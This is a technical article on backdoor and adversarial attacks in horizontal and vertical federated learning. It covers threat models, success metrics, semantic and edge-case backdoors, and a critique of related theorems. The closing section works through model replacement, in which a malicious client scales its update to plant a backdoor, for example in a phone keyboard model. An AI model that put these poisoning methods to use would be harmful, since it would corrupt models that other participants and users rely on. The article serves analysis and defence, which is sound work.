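# Backdoors and adversarial examples in horizontal and vertical federated learning

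## How the two settings work and what a participant controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several owners hold, without any of them handing the data over. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting in which each participant keeps its raw data and a central server coordinates the exchange of narrow updates used only to train the shared model.

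Because each participant keeps its own data, nobody else can check how it produced what it sends. A malicious participant can plant a backdoor by tampering with training so that the finished model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. It can also leave training alone and create an adversarial example, which is an input altered at prediction time so that the model makes a wrong prediction. How either attack works depends on how the data is divided among the participants.

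In horizontal federated learning, the participants, or clients, hold different records with the same features. The standard example is a phone keyboard, where many phones jointly train a model to guess the next word and each contributes what its user has typed. In vertical federated learning, the participants, or parties, hold different features of the same records. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to estimate the risk of insuring an applicant. A maker of wearable devices knows how active the applicant is, and a healthcare centre knows about the applicant's health. Privacy law keeps them from merging their files, but they can still train a model together.

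### A horizontal round

Typed text needs no separate labeling, because the label for each sequence of words is the word the user typed next. Each phone therefore holds complete training examples and can train a full copy of the model by itself.

A round begins when the server selects clients. Phones typically check in only when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Avent and colleagues put the number of devices in a round at roughly 50 to 5,000, out of a population of between a million and ten billion. Training a model takes roughly 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days in total.

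The server sends each selected phone the current global model, $G^t$, and a program for training it. The phone copies the model and trains the copy by gradient descent. For each small batch of the user's text, it measures the error in the copy's predictions and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that error. After one or more passes through the data, the trained copy is the phone's local model, $L_i^{t+1}$. The phone then sends back its update, the difference $L_i^{t+1} - G^t$.

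The server then averages. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write this step as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

where $n$ is the total number of clients, $m$ is the number in this round, and $\eta$ is a global learning rate that determines how far the model moves. Suppose that there are a million clients and that 1,000 of them take part. If $\eta = n/m = 1{,}000$, the factor in front of the sum is 1/1,000, and the new global model is exactly the average of the 1,000 local models. If $\eta = 1$, the factor is one in a million, and the global model moves only a thousandth of the way towards that average. The family of rules goes by the name of federated averaging, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe it as the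 most widely employed.

With either value of $\eta$, each of the 1,000 updates has a weight of 1/1,000 in the average. If a client trained a backdoor into its local model and sent the update without scaling it up, averaging would remove most of its effect, so attackers scale their updates up. Updates from honest clients also differ a good deal from one another, so an unusual update does not prove an attack. Phones hold little data and their users write about different things, which makes local models overfit and drift apart. Averaging evens out these differences.

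An update can also reveal something about the text behind it. To prevent this, an operator can add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In the usual construction, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number for every weight, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each phone's update then looks like noise to the server, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together. Training continues as before because the averaging formula needs only the sum. Much of the protocol's complexity comes from handling phones that drop out midway and leave random numbers uncancelled.

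Secure aggregation hides every client's update from the server, including an attacker's, so the server cannot inspect a suspicious update or trace it to a client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this makes their attack easier. Their argument applies only where the operator has turned on secure aggregation, which Avent and colleagues list as one of several possible additions to the aggregation step. Secure aggregation is used in practice. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), a paper on Google's phone keyboard, describes combining it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one user's data can affect the model and adds noise to mask the remaining effect.

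### A vertical step and a vertical prediction

The insurer cannot average models with the wearable maker, because a model that takes step counts as input and one that takes medical records have no weights in common. Instead, each organisation trains only its own part of the joint model, and they exchange intermediate results.

The insurer starts the collaboration by defining the task, collecting the labels (such as which past customers turned out to be high risks) and recruiting the other organisations. It is therefore the active party, which holds the labels and makes the predictions. The wearable maker and the healthcare centre are passive parties, which supply features and hold no labels. Terminology varies, and *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms active and passive clients.

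Before training, the parties must find out which customers they share. They usually do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the identifiers they all hold. Each training step then runs as follows.

1. The active party picks a batch of matched records and sends their identifiers to the passive parties.
2. Each party $k$ feeds its own features $x_k$ for those records into its bottom model $f_k$, which has weights $\theta_k$. The output is an embedding, a vector of numbers $e_k = f_k(x_k;\theta_k)$, and the party sends it to the active party in place of the raw features.
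3. The active party joins the embeddings end to end and feeds them into the top model $g$, which has weights $\psi$ and produces the prediction $\hat{y} = g(e_1,\dots,e_K;\psi)$.
4. The active party compares $\hat{y}$ with the true label, computes the loss $\ell$ and adjusts the top model to reduce it.
5. For each party it computes $\partial \ell/\partial e_k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's embedding, and sends it back.
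6. Each party uses that gradient to adjust its bottom model.

The last item is an application of the chain rule, which Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, write as a sum over the records $i$ in the batch:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_{i,k}}\,\frac{\partial e_{i,k}}{\partial \theta_k}$$

The active party sends the first factor, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. The second describes how the embedding changes with the bottom model's weights, and the passive party can compute it alone. The gradient from the active party is the only feedback a passive party gets during training. It shows in which direction, and how strongly, each number in the embedding should have changed to reduce the loss. Because the loss depends on the label, this gradient also contains information about the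 label, and some attackers use it to recover labels.

In vertical federated learning, the active party may have its own features and bottom model, or it may contribute only labels. The top model may be a fixed formula instead of a trainable network. The parties can encrypt what they exchange, and some systems use decision trees instead of neural networks. Recent research on the vertical setting has concentrated on neural networks with a trainable top model.

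The two settings differ most in how they make predictions. In a horizontal system, every phone receives the whole model and can predict on its own, whereas in a vertical system the parties must work together on each prediction. When somebody applies for insurance, the insurer sends the applicant's identifier to the wearable maker and the healthcare centre, each computes a fresh embedding, and the top model turns the embeddings into a risk estimate. A dishonest wearable maker can therefore influence each decision. In a hypothetical case described by Zhao and colleagues, it plants a backdoor during training and later sends an embedding that gets an ineligible applicant approved. The insurer cannot easily drop a party it suspects, because the top model takes that party's embedding as part of its input, so removing the party usually means rebuilding the system.

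### What a malicious participant sees, alters and lacks

The table follows the threat models of Bagdasaryan and colleagues for the client and of Zhao and colleagues for the passive party.

| | Client in a horizontal system | Passive party in a vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | The whole global model in each round that it joins; its own records and their labels | Its own features and bottom model; the identifiers in each batch; the gradient for its own embedding |
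| Can alter in training | Its data and labels, its training procedure, and the weights that it submits | Its features, its bottom model, and the embeddings that it submits |
| Can alter at prediction time | Only inputs that it can place before somebody's copy of the model | Its embedding in every prediction |
| Lacks | Other clients' data; control over their training, over the averaging and over its own selection | Labels; the top model; other parties' features and embeddings |

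An attacker who is a client in a horizontal system knows the model unusually well because the server sends clients the weights, whereas attackers on machine-learning services often have to probe the model from outside. A client that took part in an earlier round but not the current one has an outdated copy, which Avent and colleagues treat as a separate category.

A single client has limited influence on the model, and its influence shrinks as the federation grows. When a server draws a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions, it is unlikely to pick the same phone twice, so an attacker with one phone may get only one chance. An attacker who has infected many phones with malware gets more chances and can coordinate them. Horizontal systems also exist among organisations such as hospitals, typically with 2 to 100 clients, most of which take part in every round. One dishonest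 client can therefore adapt its attack as training proceeds, and Avent and colleagues warn that its effect could be enormous. Results from a simulation with thousands of phones do not apply to a consortium of ten hospitals, or vice versa. In both cases, operators often continue training a model after they deploy it, which gives attackers more time.

A passive party controls a substantial share of the top model's input in every training step and every prediction. If all parties supply embeddings of equal length, each controls half of the input when there are two parties and 6.25% when there are sixteen, which is still far more than the share of one phone in a thousand. However, the active party sees each embedding separately and can compare the parties with one another, whereas a horizontal server that uses secure aggregation cannot compare individual updates.

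Researchers disagree about how much a passive party knows about the task. Most published attacks assume it has some prior knowledge, such as a few records that it knows belong to the class it wants to target. Zhao and colleagues object that the active party has no duty to reveal anything about the task, so a realistic attacker would not even know how many classes there are. This does not seem true in every case. For example, a wearable maker approached by an insurer can guess what the insurer wants to predict. But the attacks need the labels, and guessing the purpose does not tell the wearable maker which customers the insurer has marked as high risks.

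Participants' motives also differ between the two settings. Anyone with a phone can join a keyboard federation, whereas a passive party is a known company with a contract, usually in a different industry from the active party. Liu and colleagues expect such companies to be more willing to cooperate than to compete. That makes a deliberate attack by the company itself less likely, but it does not rule out a rogue employee or an intruder in its systems.

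An attacker in any of these positions might also want to infer other participants' data. Avent and colleagues separate such inference from attacks on a model's performance, which include backdoors and adversarial examples. Inference is relevant to these attacks only when it helps carry them out, as when a passive party works out hidden labels in order to plant a backdoor. A dishonest server is a separate problem, since whoever controls the aggregation can change the model directly.

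### Measuring an attack

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, is the share of attacked inputs that produce the output the attacker wanted.

A backdoor attacker needs the backdoor to work reliably and main-task accuracy to stay high. Operators commonly test a new model by hand, compare it with the old one on some devices and release it in stages, so a keyboard model that reliably inserts the attacker's word but has become worse at everything else would probably be caught before full release. An attacker who uses adversarial examples does not have to preserve main-task accuracy, because the attack does not require changing the model.

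An attack success rate means little without a baseline. If an insurer's model approves 60 of every 100 applicants, a trigger that does nothing will appear to win approval 60% of the time, unless the tester counts only applicants whom the model would otherwise refuse. The number of classes also matters, since a 50% success rate can come from a useless attack when there are two classes but is a sign that the attack works when there are ten.

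Researchers also disagree about how long a backdoor must last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round, because they consider a security hole dangerous even when it can't be exploited every time. Zhao and colleagues want the success rate to hold across training epochs and repeated runs with different random seeds, since an attack may look good only because training stopped at a lucky moment. The looser standard suits an operator who wants to know whether a breach is possible, while the stricter one is fairer for comparing methods.

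### Where the two settings run today

Horizontal federated learning is in everyday use. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production language model in Gboard that learns from user data, including those for next-word prediction, now trains by federated learning with differential privacy. Google has replaced the older models trained without that guarantee. The federated models are small and handle prediction and completion. The large model that does Gboard's proofreading learns from synthetic text, which the small federated models help to select.

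There is less evidence of vertical systems in use, and accounts conflict. In 2022 Liu and colleagues wrote that the number of commercial projects had grown significantly. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, write that very few systems have reached real applications, and suggest that one reason is how rarely records match across databases. They drew 1,000 databases from a public collection built on Wikidata. Of the pairs that could in principle collaborate, only 0.2% had records that matched completely, as most vertical algorithms require, and another 3.5% matched in part. The collection is a rough stand-in for company files, because its tables average 118 rows and lack keys such as phone numbers, which a bank and an insurer can often use to match customers.

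Some companies report using the vertical setting. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) lists the Chinese online bank WeBank, which has built models with partner companies from invoice data, and Ant Group, which has announced a credit-risk system that draws on several data sources. In advertising, it lists ByteDance and Tencent, whose systems both use decision trees. In payments, Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, all at Visa Research, have proposed, though not necessarily deployed, cryptographic protocols for vertically split data in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026). The attacks in the vertical literature mostly target neural networks, so they do not transfer directly to the tree-based advertising systems.

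## Backdoors and adversarial examples: the difference and the borderline cases

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer it can give. The border between two regions is a decision boundary, and the model's weights determine its position. Bagdasaryan and colleagues define adversarial examples as exploiting the existing boundary and backdoor attacks as moving it. An attacker makes an adversarial example by altering an input just enough to carry it across the boundary, whereas a backdoor attacker shifts the boundary during training so that inputs of their choice end up on the wrong side.

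Let $f_w(x)$ be the answer that a model with weights $w$ gives to input $x$, and let $\tau$ be the answer the attacker wants. To make an adversarial example, the attacker leaves $w$ alone and looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f_w(x+\delta)=\tau \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, so that the altered input still passes for the original. To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a set $A$ of inputs and steers training towards weights $w'$ such that

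$$f_{w'}(x)=y \ \text{ for ordinary inputs with correct answer } y, \qquad f_{w'}(x)=\tau \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } A$$

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by the stage of the machine-learning life cycle at which they occur. According to an OECD summary, it lists evasion, the technical name for attacks with adversarial examples, separately from poisoning. In federated learning, these stages can overlap because training often continues after deployment.

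### Three kinds of backdoor

Backdoors differ in what the attacker puts in the set $A$. In a pixel-pattern backdoor, $A$ contains every image with a certain pattern, such as a small square in one corner. The attacker has to edit an image at prediction time to add the pattern.

A semantic backdoor responds to unmodified inputs that share some meaningful feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a model that labels all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds. On a phone keyboard, the feature could be the beginning of a sentence, which the model completes with the attacker's word. If the attacker chooses a feature that occurs naturally, innocent users will set off the backdoor. The attacker can instead choose something that only they own, such as a special hat.

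Edge-case backdoors use inputs that are natural but rare. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, call a set of examples $p$-edge-case if each input $x$ in it has probability $P_X(x)\le p$ for some small $p>0$. They exclude $p=0$ because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect. One of their sets consists of photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", used to attack a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images that contains no Southwest planes. Another consists of handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled "1".

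An attacker can check that such inputs are rare by passing ordinary examples through a trained network, recording the activations near its output, and fitting a statistical model to them with one cluster per class. The fitted model estimates how probable any new input is. By this estimate, the Swedish sevens were far less probable than ordinary test digits. An edge-case backdoor is thus a semantic backdoor with a rare feature. The rarity helps the attacker because few honest clients hold correctly labelled examples with that feature, and training on such examples would remove the backdoor.

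### Are pixel-pattern backdoors weaker than adversarial examples?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples. Their argument runs as follows.

1. To use a pixel-pattern backdoor, an attacker must poison the model during training.
2. The attacker must also modify the input at prediction time.
3. An attacker who can modify the input at prediction time can apply an adversarial perturbation instead, and a model that nobody has poisoned will misclassify the result.
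4. Adversarial examples therefore achieve the same result with one requirement fewer.

"Weaker" here means that the attack demands more of the attacker. It does not mean that the attack fails more often.

The argument does not apply to semantic backdoors with natural features, since these require no action at prediction time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker cannot modify the images the cars' cameras record, so an adversarial attack would require visibly altering hundreds of billboards. A backdoor would affect every car that runs the model without further work. A backdoor triggered by a special hat is less clear-cut, because someone has to wear the hat at prediction time.

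For pixel patterns, the argument depends on the claim that an adversarial perturbation is always available as a substitute. Finding one usually requires the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, and therefore the weights. Without the weights, the attacker needs many queries or a similar model on which to compute the perturbation. A trigger requires none of this at prediction time, because the attacker chose it in advance and it is the same for every image. An accomplice who knows nothing about the model can apply it.

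This advantage shrinks if one fixed pattern can fool an unpoisoned model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports such patterns, which it calls natural backdoors, even in image classifiers hardened against adversarial examples. In the lightly hardened models, patterns small enough to count as valid triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. In the most strongly hardened model, the pattern had to be larger than a valid trigger is allowed to be. An attacker still needs access to the model to find the pattern, but can then reuse it like a planted trigger.

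A trigger may also work where small perturbations fail. The usual defense against such perturbations is adversarial training, in which the operator generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained models with and without adversarial training on three image datasets. They added a small patch to 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels correct.

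| Dataset | Accuracy on adversarial examples: standard → adversarial training | Backdoor success: standard → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

On MNIST, the hardened model misclassified only 6.6% of adversarial examples, but the trigger worked two times out of three, so it was clearly the better attack. On ImageNet, the hardened model still misclassified more than 80% of adversarial examples, so an attacker had little need for a trigger. The comparison is rough because a trigger succeeds only if it produces one particular answer, while an adversarial example succeeds if it causes any error.

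Weng and colleagues attribute the rise in backdoor success to the cues that adversarially trained models learn. This training makes a model ignore faint, brittle cues and rely on conspicuous ones, such as a patch that always appears with the same class. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) describes this narrower point as more illuminating than a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

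Other experiments support the narrower reading. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) studies poisoned images with false labels and finds that adversarial training almost eliminated the backdoor. After standard training, the trigger worked every time once 5% of the training set was corrupt, whereas after adversarial training its success rate never exceeded 5%. At the 5% corruption level, the adversarially trained model also got 7% of its training examples wrong, against 1% for the standard model, which suggests that it did not learn the false labels. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) finds that the type of perturbation used in training also matters. Training on spatially distorted images gave notable protection against patches. A trigger can therefore survive adversarial training, but not reliably. All these experiments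 used a single model trained on pooled data, so they do not show how averaging across clients would change the numbers.

The argument of Bagdasaryan and colleagues is strongest in a horizontal system, because a client has the whole model and can compute adversarial perturbations at its own pace. The client gains from a pixel-pattern backdoor mainly when the model is hardened against such perturbations or when someone without access to the model has to carry out the attack.

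In a vertical system, by contrast, a passive party such as the wearable maker from the insurance example lacks the top model and receives no more gradients once training ends. It therefore cannot compute a perturbation for a new applicant in the usual way, but a trigger planted during training would still work. Modifying the input is also easy for a passive party, since it supplies part of the input to every prediction. *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that the other parties never see its raw data, so the trigger does not have to be inconspicuous. This removes most of the reason for the limit $\varepsilon$. Access during training may thus let a passive party do something that access at prediction time alone does not, and the "strictly weaker" argument does not carry over without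 further evidence.

### A theorem that links the two attacks

In the other direction, Wang and colleagues claim that a model robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples. They prove the equivalent statement that a model vulnerable to adversarial examples is also vulnerable to backdoors.

Their theorem concerns a fully connected network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. No weight matrix may lengthen a vector, so $\|W_l\|\le 1$ for every layer $l$. Let $D$ be the ordinary examples and $D_{\text{edge}}$ the attacker's inputs, each with the label the attacker wants. Feed all of them through the network and write the activations that reach layer $l$ as the rows of a matrix $X$. The theorem assumes that

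- for every input in $D_{\text{edge}}$, some perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$ makes the current model give the attacker's label;
- at some layer, the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, which makes $XX^\top$ invertible and the smallest singular value $\rho$ of $X$ positive.

It follows that an attacker could replace the weights $W_l$ of that one layer with new weights $W_l'$ so that the model gives the attacker's labels on the unperturbed inputs and its old answers on $D$. The change in the weights is bounded:

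$$\|W_l'-W_l\|\le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

The proof transfers the effect of the perturbation from the input to the weights. The old layer already produces a suitable output when it receives the perturbed input. The new layer must produce that same output for the unperturbed input and leave its outputs on ordinary data as they were. The later layers stay the same, so they turn this output into the attacker's label. Writing $\Delta = W_l'-W_l$, these conditions become

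$$\Delta X^\top = W_l E$$

where each column of $E$ shows how far the perturbation moves one input's activations, and is zero for ordinary examples. Because the rows of $X$ are independent, the equation has a solution, and the smallest one is $\Delta = W_l E\,(XX^\top)^{-1}X$. No layer lengthens a vector, so no column of $E$ is longer than $\varepsilon$. The factor $(XX^\top)^{-1}X$ has norm $1/\rho$, which gives the bound.

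For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights $(0.9, -0.1)$, and an insurer approves an applicant whenever the output is positive. An ordinary applicant with activations $(1, 0)$ scores 0.9 and is approved. The attacker's applicant has activations $(0, 1)$, scores −0.1 and is refused. Shifting those activations to $(0.2, 1)$ raises the score to 0.08, so an adversarial example exists. The attacker can instead change the weights to $(0.9, 0.08)$. The attacker's applicant then scores 0.08 with unaltered activations, and the ordinary applicant still scores 0.9. This change moves the weights by 0.18, within the bound of about 0.2.

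If we add a second ordinary applicant, with activations $(1, 1)$, any change to the two weights will alter at least one of the ordinary scores, so the construction fails. In general, the rows of $X$ can be independent only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. The last layer of the network that Wang and colleagues attack on CIFAR-10 has 512 inputs, while the dataset has 50,000 training images. The paper's "mild conditions" for the theorem are therefore hard to meet.

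The independence condition lets an attacker choose weights that give any desired outputs on the listed inputs, even if no adversarial examples exist. The adversarial examples are needed only to bound the size of the weight change. Robustness to backdoors in the theorem's sense therefore has to mean that no *small* change of weights can plant one. Even this robustness implies only that not every input in $D_{\text{edge}}$ has an adversarial example, since a model can be robust to perturbations of one input but not of the others.

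The theorem also does not describe an attack on a federation. It treats a backdoor as a finite list of inputs, so it does not show that a model trained to misclassify a hundred purple cars will misclassify another, or that it will stay accurate on new ordinary inputs. Computing $\Delta$ requires the activations of all participants' training examples, which no client has, and the theorem does not show that the change would survive averaging. The results of Weng and colleagues contradict the theorem's converse, that a model robust to adversarial examples is safe from backdoors.

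Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the change in the weights, which they use to justify edge-case inputs. The bound in the proof is $\|W_l e_i\|/\|x_i-x_j\|$, though the printed theorem has a different numerator. The vector $e_i$ is the column of $E$ for an attack input, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations of that input and of an ordinary example. If the two activations are nearly identical, the layer must change a lot to treat them differently. Rare inputs tend to lie further from ordinary ones, so this construction can plant the backdoor with a smaller change.

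### How hard is it to detect a backdoor?

The same paper argues that a defender who holds the finished model will struggle to find a backdoor in it. Suppose the defender has a function $g$ that gives the correct answer for every input. Looking for a backdoor in the network $f$ then means checking whether $f$ and $g$ differ on any input. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP.

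Their proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part logical conditions. They build a network whose output is zero everywhere if no such assignment exists and positive somewhere if one does. A method that could always determine whether this network differs from the zero function would therefore solve 3-SAT.

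The result concerns the worst case, and normally trained networks may be easier to check. It also counts any disagreement between $f$ and $g$ as a backdoor, although every real model makes errors that no attacker caused. A practical defender looks for something narrower, such as a small pattern that makes the model assign many different images to one class.

A further claim is that gradient-based methods will almost certainly miss a backdoor in a very small region of the input space. The preprint's proof compares two single-unit networks on inputs $x$ with $n$ coordinates, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1:

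$$f(x)=\max(\bar{x}-1,\,0), \qquad g(x)=\max(\bar{x}-\tfrac12,\,0)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the coordinates. The two differ only where $\bar{x}$ exceeds one half, and the proof states that this region has a probability of at most $e^{-n/2}$. By symmetry its probability is one half, so the proof fails as printed. The repair is easy. If $g$ uses a threshold of ¾ in place of ½, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the region to $e^{-n/8}$. The published version by Wang and colleagues says only that the region is "vanishingly small".

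With the repair, the claim holds for a search that starts from random inputs and follows gradients, because both functions are flat almost everywhere. It does not cover a defender who inspects the weights, and in this example such a defender would see the different thresholds at once. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes later theoretical work showing that defences exist for classes of models with bounded VC-dimension, a measure of how many points a class can label in every possible way. But the same work also constructs classes for which designing a defence is computationally infeasible.

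### Two borderline cases

An attack's name does not always show whether it is a backdoor or an adversarial example. For instance, the literature on vertical federated learning describes a "triggerless backdoor" that works at prediction time. A more reliable test is whether the attacker changed the model's decision boundary, though some attacks are still hard to classify this way.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) used a malicious client to make the global model misclassify one particular image. They divided Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, among ten clients, who all took part in every round. The malicious client chose a picture of a sandal, trained its local model to classify it as a sneaker, and scaled up the resulting update. After three rounds, the global model classified the sandal as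 a sneaker with high confidence, while its accuracy on validation images remained good.

This attack moves the model's decision boundary, so it fits the definition of a backdoor with a set $A$ that contains a single input. It is not an adversarial example, as Bhagoji and colleagues themselves note, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. Nobody alters the sandal picture, and nothing would cause a model trained without the malicious client to misclassify it. Most backdoors are useful because the attacker can apply a pattern or feature to new inputs, but this one has no such pattern or feature. The attacker must know the exact input before training ends. That could suit somebody who wants one known photograph to pass a filter, but success on one picture of a sandal does not show that the model would misclassify another picture of the same sandal. A success rate over many inputs cannot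 measure an attack on a single input, so Bhagoji and colleagues report the model's confidence in the wrong label. The attack closely matches the backdoor in Wang and colleagues' theorem, because both are defined by a fixed list of inputs.

The attack by Chen and colleagues combines both mechanisms. A lending platform, acting as a passive party, wants a credit model to approve applicants with poor credit. It knows only that the task has two classes, one much more common than the other, and uses this imbalance to guess the class of a few training records. It then alternates between two steps at certain points in training.

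1. It uses the gradients from the active party to compute a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that pushes many different records towards the target class. This perturbation becomes the trigger.
2. It adds the trigger to its own training features. The labels stay as they are, because it cannot reach them. As training continues, the joint model learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

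At prediction time, the platform adds the trigger to an applicant's features. Chen and colleagues report success rates above 90%, and up to 100%, in various tests on two credit datasets, with main-task performance unaffected. They also measure how often applicants already in the target class stay there when the trigger is present, because the platform does not know which applicants need it.

Computing the perturbation would by itself be an ordinary adversarial attack, because it searches for an existing weakness in the model. Training on the trigger then deepens that weakness, which makes the whole procedure a backdoor. A high success rate on the poisoned model doesn't show how much each part contributes, so an experimenter can apply the same trigger to a model trained without it. The success rate on that model is due to the adversarial perturbation, and any additional success on the poisoned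 model is due to the backdoor.

Horizontal systems have similar hybrids. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) contrasts triggers chosen independently of the model, such as a logo or a sticker, with triggers that malicious clients optimise against it. *PerDoor* (2022) uses adversarial perturbations to make a different trigger for each input, because defenders can more easily remove a backdoor that uses one uniform pattern. These triggers are much less convenient than a sticker, which anyone with a copy can use, because somebody has to compute a new perturbation for each image.

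## Model replacement: how one client's update survives averaging

The simplest way for a client to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which it corrupts its own training examples but otherwise follows the protocol. To make the global model label green cars as birds, the client adds pictures of green cars labelled "bird" to its data. Data poisoning takes little effort when one organisation trains a model on pooled data. Bhagoji and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 50 mislabelled examples made a deep network misclassify a chosen input with high confidence.

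The same method failed in their federation of ten clients. The malicious client gave one picture a wrong label and added 1,000 copies of it to its share of about 6,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures. The global model did not learn the wrong label, even when a little random noise made the copies differ from one another.

### Why mislabelled data is not enough

One reason is dilution. Take a model with a single weight, currently 0.50, and suppose the attacker wants it to be 0.90. There are $n = 100$ clients and the global learning rate is $\eta = 1$, so the server multiplies each update by $\eta/n = 1/100$. The attacker trains its local copy until the weight reaches 0.90 and sends the difference, 0.40. If the other clients' updates cancel out, the new global weight is

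$$0.50 + \frac{0.40}{100} = 0.504$$

The attacker can try again whenever the server selects it, but each attempt closes only 1% of the remaining gap, so getting halfway to 0.90 would take 69 attempts. If the server picks ten of the 100 clients per round, it selects the attacker about once every ten rounds, and 69 attempts would take nearly 700 rounds.

Meanwhile, the honest clients keep training. Some may have correctly labelled pictures of green cars, which teach the model the right answer again. Clients without such pictures still shift the weights the backdoor depends on. Neural networks often lose one task while training on another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who relies on data poisoning has to be selected often, and that even then the backdoor builds up very slowly.

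Uneven data can weaken a backdoor further. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) varied how many classes each client could hold. Half of the clients in each round were malicious, and each put a trigger on half of its examples. As the data became more uneven, the median attack success rate fell and results varied more between runs. Zawad and colleagues suggest that a client with only a few classes overfits to the features of those classes, which outweigh the trigger. But they also found that an attacker can recover much of the lost success rate by poisoning only the last batches of its local training, so that little clean training follows.

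### Solving the averaging formula for the attacker

The alternative is model poisoning, which means corrupting the update itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues treat the averaging formula as an equation to solve. Let $X$ be the model that the attacker wants the server to end up with, and let $\tilde L$ be the local model that the attacker should submit to get it. If the attacker is one of $m$ clients in the round, the server computes

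$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\left(\tilde L - G^t\right) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

Setting $G^{t+1} = X$ and solving for $\tilde L$ gives

$$\tilde L = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The attacker has $G^t$ from the server and has trained $X$ itself, but it does not know the last term, which is the sum of the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop this term. Their reason is that once the global model is close to convergence, honest clients pull it in different directions and their updates nearly cancel. What remains is

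$$\tilde L \approx G^t + \gamma\left(X - G^t\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

In model replacement, the attacker trains a backdoored model, subtracts the global model from it, multiplies the difference by $\gamma$ and sends the result. In the one-weight example, $\gamma$ is 100, so the attacker sends 40 instead of 0.40. The server multiplies this by 1/100 as before, and the global weight moves to 0.90 in a single round.

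If the honest updates do not cancel, putting the attacker's submission back into the averaging formula shows how far the result misses its target:

$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The error is the step that the honest clients would have caused anyway. If nine honest clients each send an update of 0.10, together they move the weight by 0.009, and it lands on 0.909. If $\eta$ were 10, the global model would move all the way to the average of the ten local models. The attacker would then need to scale by only 10, but the same honest updates would push the weight to 0.99. Early in training, when honest updates are large and mostly agree, such a step may damage the backdoor.

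A client that does not know $n$ or $\eta$ can increase the scaling factor each time it takes part and test whether the next global model contains the backdoor. The factor does not have to be exact. In the example, scaling by 50 would move the weight to 0.70, which may be far enough for the backdoor to work. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got high backdoor accuracy with factors below $n/\eta$ on a word-prediction task, and factors well above it did not ruin the model's ordinary predictions.

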